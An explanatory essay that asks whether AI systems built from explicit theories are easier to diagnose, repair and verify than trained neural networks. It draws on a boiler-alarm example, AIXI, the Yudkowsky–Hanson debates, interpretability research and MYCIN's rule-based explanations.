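# Would AI built on an explicit theory be easier to diagnose, repair and verify than trained neural networks?

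## Two ways to build an AI system, and what diagnosis, repair and verification mean

Engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two broad ways. They can build a theory-based system by specifying each part and its job from an explicit theory of the task, or of intelligence in general. Or they can train a neural network, a web of simple numerical units, by having a computer adjust the numbers inside it on examples until the outputs are right. Language models, which predict text and underlie today's chatbots and agents, are trained networks.

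The division roughly follows an old one between two research programmes. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules, logic and search, while connectionism builds it from networks of simple units with adjustable connections. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, an essay in the computing magazine CACM, Walid Saba recalls a warning from John McCarthy, a founder of the field and an advocate of logic, that AI built by empirical methods might work without even its designers understanding how. If McCarthy was right, an explicit design should make faults easier to find, fix and rule out. These three tasks are easiest to explain with a very small system, such as a boiler alarm with three sensors.

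### The alarm as rules

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger structure called an expression. Processes in the machine create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. In a boiler controller, the stored pattern for "valve shut" designates the state of a real valve.

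Two rules make up the alarm:

- Pressure rule: if the pressure is high and the valve is shut, sound the alarm.
- Temperature rule: if the temperature is past its limit, sound the alarm.

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules through a general inference procedure. The procedure compares the premises of each rule with the facts in memory, adds to memory the conclusion of any rule whose premises all hold, and repeats until nothing new follows. Nothing in the procedure is specific to boilers, so it would work just as well with rules about tax law.

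### The alarm as a network

The variables $p$, $v$ and $t$ stand for high pressure, a shut valve and excessive temperature, and each is 1 if true and 0 if false. A unit multiplies each input by a number called the connection's weight and adds the products. It switches on (gives 1) if the sum exceeds another number, called its bias. Units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units.

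Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give a recipe for turning rules into weights. Every premise gets the same weight $w$; they found that 4 works well. A unit that needs all of its $P$ premises gets the bias $(P - \tfrac{1}{2})w$, which only the full set can exceed. A unit that needs any one of several gets $w/2$. Their recipe would wire the temperature sensor straight to the output, but here it gets a hidden unit of its own, so that each rule has one. This is network AB:

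- A switches on if $4p + 4v > 6$
- B switches on if $4t > 2$
- the alarm sounds if $4A + 4B > 2$

A is the pressure rule and B is the temperature rule. Now take network CD:

- C switches on if $4p + 4t > 2$
- D switches on if $4v + 4t > 2$
- the alarm sounds if $4C + 4D > 6$

| Pressure high | Valve shut | Temperature past limit | A | B | C | D | Alarm (both networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
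| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs agree for every input, because "(p or t) and (v or t)" is logically equivalent to "(p and v) or t". But neither C nor D implements one of the two rules by itself. C turns on when the pressure is high or the temperature is excessive, and D turns on when the valve is shut or the temperature is excessive, so no separate part implements the temperature rule.

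Nobody has to choose such weights by hand, because gradient descent can adjust them repeatedly, in small steps, in the direction that reduces a measured error. This requires units that respond smoothly instead of switching abruptly, so each unit outputs $1/(1+e^{-(s-b)})$, where $s$ is the weighted sum and $b$ the bias. The output is close to 0 when the sum is well below the bias and close to 1 when it is well above. Suppose the alarm unit outputs 0.7 when the right answer is 0, and one of its weights, now 4, multiplies a signal of 0.9. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, it rises with that weight at a rate of 0.7 (the difference) × 0.7 × 0.3 (the slope of the response curve) × 0.9 (the signal), or about 0.13. A step of size 1 therefore lowers the weight to 3.87. The computer extends the same calculation back to the weights of the hidden units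 and repeats the process for many examples.

Training reduces an error measured only on the network's output. An arrangement like CD can reduce that error as far as one like AB can, so plain training doesn't favour the network whose units match somebody's rules. Saba goes further in a CACM essay, arguing that networks are unexplainable because their architecture disperses a computation into meaningless "microfeatures". CD is a small example of this dispersal. But AB is made of the same sort of units and weights and is as legible as the rules, so the problem comes from how the weights arose, not from the architecture.

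When no designer has assigned jobs to a network's units, researchers have to work out afterwards what the units do. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal quantities and computations in a trained network produce its behaviour. Researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the network's activity that stand for something describable. Even in a tiny network, more than one explanation can fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They then tested every part of the network on its own. They found 85 parts that did the task perfectly and, for each of these, an average of 535.8 ways to label its units as logic gates consistently with their activity. Larger networks of the same design had more possible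 interpretations. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may be good enough for prediction and control without being the only one. Still, their results are a reason not to treat the first neat interpretation of C or D as the design.

### One fault, planted three times

To score a method of finding faults, researchers need cases where they know the answer, so they insert a defect on purpose, called a planted fault. For example, the alarm might sound when the pressure is high, the valve is open and the temperature is normal, even though it should stay silent. Each version of the alarm can be altered to make this mistake and no other.

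In the rule-based system, somebody has deleted the condition "and the valve is shut" from the pressure rule. The engineer lists the rules that fired, finds only the pressure rule, and reads its one remaining premise. Anyone who knows what the alarm is for can see which condition is missing.

In network AB, the pressure weight into A is 8 instead of 4, so high pressure alone exceeds the bias of 6. The engineer finds A on and B off. A is meant to detect high pressure combined with a shut valve, but the valve is open. The fault is therefore in A, which has few numbers to check.

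In network CD, the bias of D is −2 instead of 2, so D never switches off. The engineer finds C on, D on, and a sum of 8 against a bias of 6. Each unit has done its arithmetic correctly. The engineer has no record of what D was for, and negative biases are not unusual in a trained network. Because there are only eight possible inputs, the engineer can tabulate D's behaviour and suspect D because it is always on. In a network of a million units, the same test would also flag a great many units that are working correctly.

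Diagnosis means finding the part or cause responsible for a wrong behaviour. Newell and Simon thought programs were well suited to it because "we can open them up and look inside" and relate their structure to their behaviour. Network CD is just as open, since the engineer can print all eleven of its numbers, including the zero weights. But it has never had the relation between structure and behaviour that AB got from its designers.

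Repair means changing the system so that the fault goes and the rest of its behaviour stays the same. The second condition is the hard one to meet. Raising the alarm unit's bias in CD from 6 to 9 removes the false alarm but also prevents every true one, since the sum can never exceed 8. Restoring D's bias is a proper repair. Leaving D broken and changing C to switch on if $4p + 4v + 8t > 6$ is also a proper repair, because C alone then determines the alarm and all eight outputs are right. A repair can therefore meet this definition even if nobody has restored or understood the original arrangement.

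Rules have a similar problem. With two rules, restoring a premise disturbs nothing else, but Towell and Shavlik point out that as interactions multiply in a rule set, it becomes difficult to predict all the effects of changing one rule. Neither rules nor weights necessarily include the design rationale, the reasons why a part is as it is. If a rule sets a temperature limit of 180 degrees without giving the reason, an engineer who fits a new boiler cannot tell from the rule whether 180 is still right.

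### Specification and verification

All three diagnoses relied on knowing what the alarm should do. The specification is the exact statement of this: for every combination of the three inputs, the alarm sounds if and only if either the pressure is high and the valve is shut, or the temperature is past its limit. Verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated range. Here there are only eight combinations, so checking that the alarm responds correctly to all eight is a proof. Five correct results would not be enough, because the alarm could still fail on the other three.

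Real sensors deliver numbers rather than yes or no, and no finite run of tests covers every pressure between 10 and 12 bar. The requirement then takes the form that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives as standard,

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

that is, whenever an input $x$ meets the precondition $P$, the output $f(x)$ of the network meets the postcondition $Q$. For the boiler, $P$ might be "pressure between 10 and 12 bar, valve shut" and $Q$ "alarm on". A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a statement automatically, as *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) defines the task.

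Properties of this form constrain a network's inputs and outputs, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states explicitly that they do not consider its internals. So the sound versions of AB and CD both pass. An engineer can verify a network without being able to read it, at least when it is small enough, and having readable units does not replace the proof. Verification and diagnosis can each be possible without the other, so an argument that theory helps with one does not automatically apply to the other.

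A proof also shows only that a system meets its specification, which may be incomplete. If the designers forgot to require an alarm when the pressure sensor is dead, the rules and both networks pass verification and the boiler is still unsafe. The boiler is an easy case because its specification is a single sentence, whereas nobody has an exact statement, in terms of pixels, of which photographs show a cat.

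### What a theory can be a theory of

"Built on a theory" doesn't specify what the theory is about. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the solution of an information-processing problem into a theory of the computation, which explains what is to be computed and why, and an algorithm for computing it. Many algorithms can carry out the same computation, as AB and CD do. For the alarm, a theory of the task is the physical explanation that high pressure is dangerous when the valve is shut because the steam can't escape.

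A theory of the reasoning procedure describes how the system gets from facts to conclusions, and might include a proof that the procedure finds everything the rules imply. A theory of the learning algorithm describes how the system changes with data. Learned content is separate, and consists of the regularities the system has picked up, such as C's mixture of pressure and temperature. A theory of the training process would explain why this algorithm, with these data and starting weights, produced CD when it could have produced AB.

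Trained networks do have some theory behind them, because gradient descent, the method used to train them, has an exact mathematical description. But engineers usually lack a theory of what the network has learned, and a symbolic system that learns can leave them with a similar gap. Soar, a long-running symbolic design for intelligent agents, runs rules whose preconditions match its working memory. It can also write new rules for itself, which *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens to updating its own source code. The new rules are in a readable notation, which is an advantage over weights, but no designer stated them or checked them against the task.

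Several explicit theories aim at intelligence as a whole:

- The physical symbol system hypothesis of Newell and Simon holds that a machine which builds and transforms symbol structures has what general intelligence requires, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be such a machine.
- Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of task-independent memories and processes for an agent, and its main aim, according to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, is general AI agents with complex cognitive abilities.
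- ACT-R is a cognitive architecture with a similar structure, whose primary purpose is to model human behaviour.
- AIXI, due to Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings by simplicity and acts for the greatest expected reward.
- Probabilistic programs express knowledge as programs that make random choices, and treat reasoning as working out which choices would explain the observations.
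- Active inference, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, derives both perception and action from one quantity, roughly the mismatch between an agent's model of the world and its sensations, which the agent keeps low.
- NARS, Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, starts from the premise that intelligence is adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources, and uses a logic in which every belief carries a measure of its evidence.

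They differ in how much they would help an engineer with a broken alarm. Newell and Simon compare their hypothesis, which identifies a class of systems but not their particular rules, to the doctrine that living things consist of cells. Soar and ACT-R are far more specific about memory, choice and learning, but Laird notes that, with few exceptions, their built-in processes respond to the form of an agent's data and not to what the data are about. An engineer could understand Soar completely and still need a theory of boilers to know whether its rule about the valve is correct.

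Symbolic systems and theory-based systems therefore overlap but are not the same. A programmer can add rules one at a time, each to fix the latest problem, and end up with what Marr called "a large program without much of a theory". He thought most AI programs up to 1977 lacked a clean theory of what they computed, though he did not blame this entirely on carelessness. Some problems may have no such theory, because they involve many simultaneous processes whose interaction can't be described more simply than by the interaction itself. He suggested protein folding as a possible example. A neural network can also be built from a theory, as AB was from two rules about steam. Towell and Shavlik applied their method to rules from molecular biology and then trained the resulting networks by gradient descent, which could move the weights away from the values set by the rules.

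## The case that a theory makes faults findable, and the main objections

The fault planted in network AB was easy to find because the engineer could compare what unit A did with the job it had. Advocates of explicit design hope for the same in systems far larger than a boiler alarm. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The design gives each part a job.
2. Each job implies an intermediate result that somebody can check.
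3. The system's competence lies in those parts, and not in learned content that nobody has labelled.
4. Researchers can find a theory of intelligence that supports such a design.

If all four are true, a wrong output means that either some part failed to do its job or the theory is mistaken. An engineer who checks the intermediate results will eventually find the part that failed, or find that every part did its job and the mistake is in the theory. The engineer can't search Network CD this way, because nobody wrote down what C and D were supposed to do.

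### Parts with jobs, and results to check

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser gathered earlier statements of this view in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

Fox wrote in 1993 that many branches of engineering had moved beyond purely empirical testing because they had strong design theories. With such a theory, designers "can confidently predict failure modes" before they build anything. A bridge engineer, for instance, can calculate which strut will buckle first and under what load. Fox thought that well-defined specification languages and verification procedures might bring the same benefit to AI, but he warned that they protect only against hazards the designers have foreseen.

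Galliers made a related case for logic in 1988. Designers who write their theory of an agent as logical axioms can check it for contradictions and for behaviour they did not expect when they described the agent in English. Galliers contrasted this with ordinary program code, where the properties of interacting agents are often implicit in the whole system, so nobody can investigate what any single part contributes. Even hand-written software can therefore lack parts with distinct functions.

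Where designers do assign the jobs, faults are easier to find. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Because people coded Deep Blue by hand, an engineer can take any piece of the code and see everything it does and how it relates to the rest. If a program of this kind gives away a knight, either it did not search far enough ahead to find the capture, or it found the capture and gave the resulting position too high a score. An engineer can inspect both the search depth and the scores, and a strong player can tell when a score is absurd.

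Muehlhauser ends MIRI's essay with three open questions. One is about scale. A logical system of 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes (a diagram of variables, with probabilities for how each depends on others), but it's unclear which would be easier at 100,000. An engineer can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to a statement, and a large rule set may offer nothing comparable. Muehlhauser also asks whether labels such as "logic-based" predict transparency at all, since engineers can express the same probabilistic model in either form. The boiler networks suggest that these labels are a poor guide, because AB and CD are the same kind of system but only AB is legible.

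His remaining question, which may matter most to the argument, is how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. If most of it comes from the interface, better tools for looking inside trained networks could shrink the advantage of explicit design, and that advantage would be weak evidence for the value of theory itself.

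### Knowledge that people type in and knowledge that a system learns

Any system with general intelligence has to know an enormous number of ordinary facts, such as that tyres are usually black. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this creates a dilemma. People can enter the facts by hand, as the Cyc project set out to do for common sense, but this is extremely laborious, if it is possible at all. Or they can let a learning algorithm pick the facts up, but this produces a huge collection of unlabelled regularities. A typical one might be that when patterns 24,953 and 758,463 are both active, pattern 217,364 becomes slightly more likely. The system's behaviour depends on that collection, so engineers who understand the learning algorithm completely would still struggle to explain a particular action.

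Byrnes thinks that only the learning route could lead to powerful general AI. His argument applies to any algorithm that gathers knowledge from data, not just neural networks.

The economist Robin Hanson had put similar weight on knowledge when he debated Yudkowsky over how far one AI project could pull ahead of the others. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued that nobody could build a working cell or a developed economy that way, because these need a lot of good content as well as good structure. His prediction about raw data now looks wrong, but his claim that a capable system is mostly content, with architecture a small part, supports Byrnes's side of the argument.

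A system written in readable notation can still lack labels that explain what its parts do. Genetic programming breeds computer programs by random change and recombination and keeps the ones that score best. A programmer can read every line of the resulting code, but Melanie Mitchell, quoted in MIRI's essay, wrote in 1998 that the evolved programs are often very long, with many irrelevant pieces attached to the working core, and that finding the core by hand is sometimes almost impossible. Muehlhauser makes the same point about Bayesian networks, which people usually count among the more transparent methods. He writes that one with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept need not be any clearer than a large neural network.

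The dilemma doesn't always apply. For a narrow task, people can type in everything that matters, as the boiler rules show. There may also be a middle way, in which designers name the variables and data supply only the numbers. Byrnes mentions probabilistic programming as a possible case, but says he either doesn't understand such plans for general AI or doesn't believe them. Designers also have to make sure that a named variable keeps its meaning, because further training can make a unit's label wrong, as it could in Towell and Shavlik's networks.

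### AIXI: an explicit theory with an unlabelled world model

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, shows how complete a theory can be and still leave this problem. The agent acts in numbered steps. At each step it takes an action $a$, then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number. At step $k$, AIXI chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

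It is easiest to read from the right:

- $q$ is a computer program that might describe the agent's surroundings, and $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program.
- The condition under the last sum admits $q$ only if, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it outputs exactly the listed observations and rewards. Up to step $k-1$ these are what the agent has actually experienced, so experience eliminates every program that got the past wrong.
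- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs, which are simpler hypotheses, count for more.
- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the last step, $m$.
- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ takes in every response the surroundings might give, and each $\max$ assumes that the agent will choose its best action when that step comes.
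- $\arg\max$ picks the present action with the highest weighted total.

No computer can run AIXI, because none can carry out its sum over all programs. But the theory defines prediction, the weighing of hypotheses and choice exactly, so an engineer could check an approximation of AIXI against each definition.

Suppose such an agent runs the boiler and has one step left. The pressure is high, and the agent can open the valve or wait. Suppose also that only two programs fit its history (in reality there would be infinitely many). One is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for waiting and 0 for opening the valve. The other is 12 bits long and predicts the reverse. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, so waiting scores four times as high as opening the valve, and the agent waits until the boiler bursts.

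The engineer can check the lengths, weights, sums and choice, and finds them all correct. The theory has narrowed the search to the 10-bit program, whose prediction was wrong, but it doesn't help find the fault inside that program. The formula doesn't require a program to have a part for pressure or a part for the valve, and no designer wrote the program or named its parts. If a program arranged like AB and another arranged like CD both fitted the history, both would remain and add their weight to the decision. The agent's model of the world is the whole weighted set of programs.

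AIXI meets the requirement that a system have parts with jobs and checkable results, but its competence does not lie in those parts, since all its knowledge about boilers is in programs it found by search.

Even so, the engineer could read off how much reward the agent expected from each action, and so could see that it waited because it expected more reward from waiting. Network CD would not have provided that information. Byrnes concedes that a system with learned knowledge and an explicit design around it could be more explainable than current AI, in the way that people can explain their decisions to one another without being able to explain them neuron by neuron. He adds that explaining such a system would be easier if different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts as people do.

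MIRI's later research, called agent foundations, was mostly about the explicit part of such a design. Its researchers looked for mathematical accounts of how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet had time to work out, and about a world that contains the agent itself, which AIXI cannot do. *Understandability principle*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives a motive for this kind of work: the more designers understand of what goes on inside an AI, the more likely they are to align it, that is, to make its aims the ones they intended. The page derives some design goals from this principle, such as giving an AI explicitly represented preferences, but admits that the broadest form of the principle applies so widely that it may do little more than win easy approval. Explicitly represented preferences would help an engineer find out what an agent was trying to do, but if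 they are defined in terms of concepts the agent has learned, the engineer still has to find out what those concepts are.

### Whether there is a theory to find

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that intelligence has a compact theory. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he criticised both the symbolic and connectionist camps for imitating physics, where a few assumptions explain a great deal. He argued that thinking depends on thousands of specialised subsystems in the brain, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years, rather than on a few fundamental principles. AI researchers should therefore "take our cue from biology rather than from physics".

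Minsky's evidence was that engineers had built robots that could compete with trained workers at assembling intricate machinery, but none that could help with ordinary housework. Conditions in a factory are constrained, so rules hold reliably there, but every widening of the domain brings more exceptions. Minsky thought that symbolic AI researchers had worried about logical consistency and provability too early, and that connectionists had made the opposite mistake by giving their learning systems as little structure as possible. He wanted large systems that combine many kinds of representation, with managers that switch to another method when one gets stuck.

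If Minsky was right, AI has no counterpart of Maxwell's equations from which to derive a design. Much of the argument about finding faults could still hold, because an engineer can check whether each of thousands of specialised subsystems performs its function, even if those functions don't follow from one principle. But somebody must first specify all the functions and how the subsystems interact. Switching to another method when one fails makes such a system robust, but it also makes some faults harder to notice, because the system may keep working despite them.

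Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the pessimism. They point out that scientists have repeatedly called something unknowable, as the vitalists did with life, and turned out to be wrong. They also point out that more or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes later let them build nuclear reactors, whereas bees build hives and cannot build dams. This suggests some common pattern that evolution could use again and again, rather than a separate evolved brain region for every human skill. They regard some of the questions as already answered, including how to define the simplicity of a hypothesis. One answer they name is the Solomonoff prior, the idea behind the term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ in Hutter's formula.

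The regularity argument is the best of these, but it isn't enough to show that a theory would make faults findable. People may be able to make both handaxes and reactors because they have a general ability to learn. A theory of that ability would be a theory of the learning algorithm, and the knowledge of flint and uranium would still be learned content. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with fire has the same problem. They write that chemists understand what fire is, even though nobody may ever be able to say which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float away. Diagnosis often requires that kind of specific answer about why a particular system did what it did on a particular input.

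In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson raised the practical objection that some systems are just a mass of details, and anyone who wants to master them has to master the details. He added that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often such insights come and how many the job would take, and he found the record discouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people will find them in reasonable time. In a public debate in 2011, Hanson compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a good city, which is spread over thousands of little things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. The difference matters for repair because a mechanic can usually find out why a car has stopped, but a city in decline may have no single broken part.

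The two sides have moved closer, at least on timing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity is nowhere near a mature science of intelligence but could achieve one in the future. An engineer choosing a design today therefore has only theories of particular tasks and partial theories of reasoning and learning.

### What became of the doubts of 2008

Yudkowsky had been calling for such a theory for years. His *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) recounts a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky told him that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." He added that people need a concept of aerodynamic lift to build a flying machine, and that observing that birds somehow fly is not enough.

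He criticised symbolic AI too. His list of ways to avoid understanding intelligence includes both running neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain and programming in a vast number of common-sense facts in the hope that intelligence will emerge. He complained that connectionists faulted logical AI for being insufficiently parallel or fuzzy, but never asked its builders to explain, step by step, how logical deductions would add up to intelligence. He thought they didn't ask because they could not have answered the same question about their own systems. In the same year he called a neural network more analysable than a logic program whose meaning comes from the person typing in the symbols, because more of the real work happens on the chip, where he could look at it. He also admired a running robot whose builders knew exactly how its network worked. It had about twenty neurons,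 each with its own name and equation.

The scepticism fared badly as a forecast about capability. Trained networks now converse fluently and play chess at a superhuman level, and nobody needed a theory of intelligence to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that the field advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs after attempts to understand intelligence had stagnated. Later readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts disagree about how wrong he was. Some defend him by saying that he was attacking only the argument that networks would work because they superficially resemble the brain. His critics answer that he said copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually succeed without understanding, but conspicuously did not express the same confidence in neural networks. The tone of the posts supports the critics, although he never literally wrote that networks could not work.

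The success of neural networks does not refute the claim about opacity. In the conversation he reported, Yudkowsky did not dispute that networks solve problems; he objected to not knowing how they do it. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the first hot-air balloons to carry people, believed that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted the balloons. They rose anyway, but a crew that shared this belief and found its balloon sinking might well have tried to make the fire smokier. People can build something that works with a wrong theory or none, and then lack the knowledge they need when it fails.

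### Whether engineers already understand trained networks

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks are not mysterious and that calling them black boxes is inappropriate at best and malicious at worst. People designed and built the networks, so people know their mechanical structure. They also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. Unpredictability does not set networks apart, because every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, sometimes behaves in ways nobody can predict. In the view of Guest and colleagues, saying that we don't understand networks mainly helps to sell AI by mystifying it.

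They also argue from the example of logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that scientists understand well and that closely resembles a single unit of a network. They ask why people who understand one unit would not understand thousands.

In a blog post replying to the paper, kripken, who comes from computer science and neuroscience, uses Marr's distinction between a computation and the algorithms that can carry it out. Engineers know a network's goal and its arithmetic, but they often don't know the algorithm in between. A single unit can compute only very simple functions, but a large enough network can approximate practically any function, so people have to investigate which of the many possible algorithms a given network has ended up with.

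If a chess player learns that a program never looks more than three moves ahead, the player can prepare threats that take four moves to appear. Knowing that the program is meant to win, or having access to the computer it runs on, would not by itself reveal this weakness. An engineer also needs to know about the three-move limit to fix it.

Guest and colleagues are right that networks contain no mysterious ingredient, and that knowing a network's purpose and structure is one kind of understanding. But the engineer already had that understanding of network CD, and it was not enough to show that D was at fault.

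The two sides disagree less than the word "mysticism" suggests. As kripken reports, Guest and colleagues accept that people do not understand the compressed data that a network stores. kripken prefers to describe this as a gap in understanding algorithms, but argues that the two descriptions are equivalent because how a network compresses its data is a question about algorithms. On either description, engineers lack an account of what the network has learned. Byrnes's dilemma implies that they would also lack one for a theory-based system once it had learned most of what it knows.

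## How a rule-based system explains its conclusions

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, learned nothing from data, so Byrnes's dilemma does not apply to it. Physicians and programmers entered all of its knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. MYCIN is therefore a test of whether readable knowledge is enough to make a system's mistakes understandable.

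### From a goal to a question

The rules for the boiler alarm worked forwards, from facts to their consequences. MYCIN uses backward chaining instead. It starts with a goal, which is a question it has to answer, and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. The premises of those rules become new goals, and this continues until the program reaches a question only the doctor can answer.

Suppose the goal is to find out which organisms are causing a patient's meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives three of MYCIN's rules that lead from this goal to a single question:

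- Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).
- Rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection), then the patient is not immunosuppressed.

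The program goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the rules that draw conclusions about the organisms, and comes to Rule 543.
2. It checks the premises in the order in which the author wrote them. The first three already hold.
3. The fourth is still open, so whether the patient is receiving corticosteroids becomes a new goal. Rule 395 could settle it.
4. Rule 395 depends on whether the patient is immunosuppressed, which becomes the next goal. Rule 343 could settle that.
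5. Rule 343 depends on whether the patient is a compromised host, and MYCIN asks the doctor.

If the doctor answers no, Rule 343 fires, then Rule 395 fires, and Rule 543 fails at its fourth premise. MYCIN then moves on to the next rule about organisms. It tries every relevant rule, a cautious strategy that suits medicine.

The numbers in Rule 543 are certainty factors. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors $CF_1$ and $CF_2$, MYCIN combines them as

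$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2(1 - CF_1).$$

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the gap that the first left below certainty, and the order of the rules makes no difference. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collected the project's results. Its closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, acknowledges that this scheme has a weakness, because many small pieces of evidence can push every hypothesis close to certainty. For example, twenty-one rules worth only 0.2 each combine to more than 0.99.

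MYCIN also ignores any premise with a certainty of 0.2 or less, to avoid asking the doctor about remote possibilities. Two rules worth 0.1 each combine to 0.19, which just misses this threshold. Rule authors knew about the threshold and sometimes chose their numbers with it in mind. They also let the numbers reflect both how likely an organism was and how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that their attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed. The exact values mattered little, since the program worked about as well whether a rule was worth 0.7 or 0.8. But a doctor who sees 0.4 beside *E. coli* can't tell how much of it reflects likelihood and how much reflects danger.

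### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group realised that an English version would help doctors too. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for such a program.

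Both commands use a history tree that MYCIN builds as it runs. The tree links each goal to the rules MYCIN tried for it, and each rule to the goals its premises raised.

Each WHY command moves further up the tree. If a doctor types WHY when MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, the program prints Rule 343 and explains that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up Rule 395 and the question of corticosteroids. A third brings up Rule 543 and lists the three premises already established, the one still open, and the organisms the rule would implicate.

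The doctor can use HOW to move down the tree. Suppose the doctor answers no when asked whether the patient is a compromised host, and later asks how MYCIN knows that the patient has not received corticosteroids. The program cites Rule 395, and the doctor can follow its premise down to Rule 343 and then to the answer about the compromised host. If the doctor now remembers that the patient takes steroids for asthma, the doctor has traced the error to that answer.

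This kind of trace is accurate because it is a record of the computation. The program concluded that there were no steroids by applying Rule 395, and the explanation is Rule 395 translated into English. As long as the recording and translation work properly, MYCIN can't use one rule and cite another. If a rule is wrong, the mistake is visible in the trace. A language model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced its answer.

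But MYCIN treats WHY only as a request for the rule that needs the information and the goal that the rule serves. A doctor might instead want to know why the rule is true, or why MYCIN asks this question before another. MYCIN doesn't have the information to answer either.

### From a rejected conclusion to a missing rule

Davis also built TEIRESIAS, a program that helps an expert who disagrees with MYCIN to find the rule responsible. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, presents a full session. MYCIN has named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of an infection. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two other organisms, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the organism that should not be there:

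1. It displays Rule 184, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if the organism has certain laboratory properties and its category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says that it should not have applied, because MYCIN should have known the category. It was Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
2. TEIRESIAS lists the two rules that could have concluded this category and marks the premise at which each failed. One of them, for example, applies only to infections acquired in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have fired.
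3. A rule must therefore be missing. The expert supplies one: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae.
4. TEIRESIAS adds this as Rule 383 and runs the case again. All three errors have gone, because knowing the category stops Rule 184 and allows another rule to conclude the two missing organisms.

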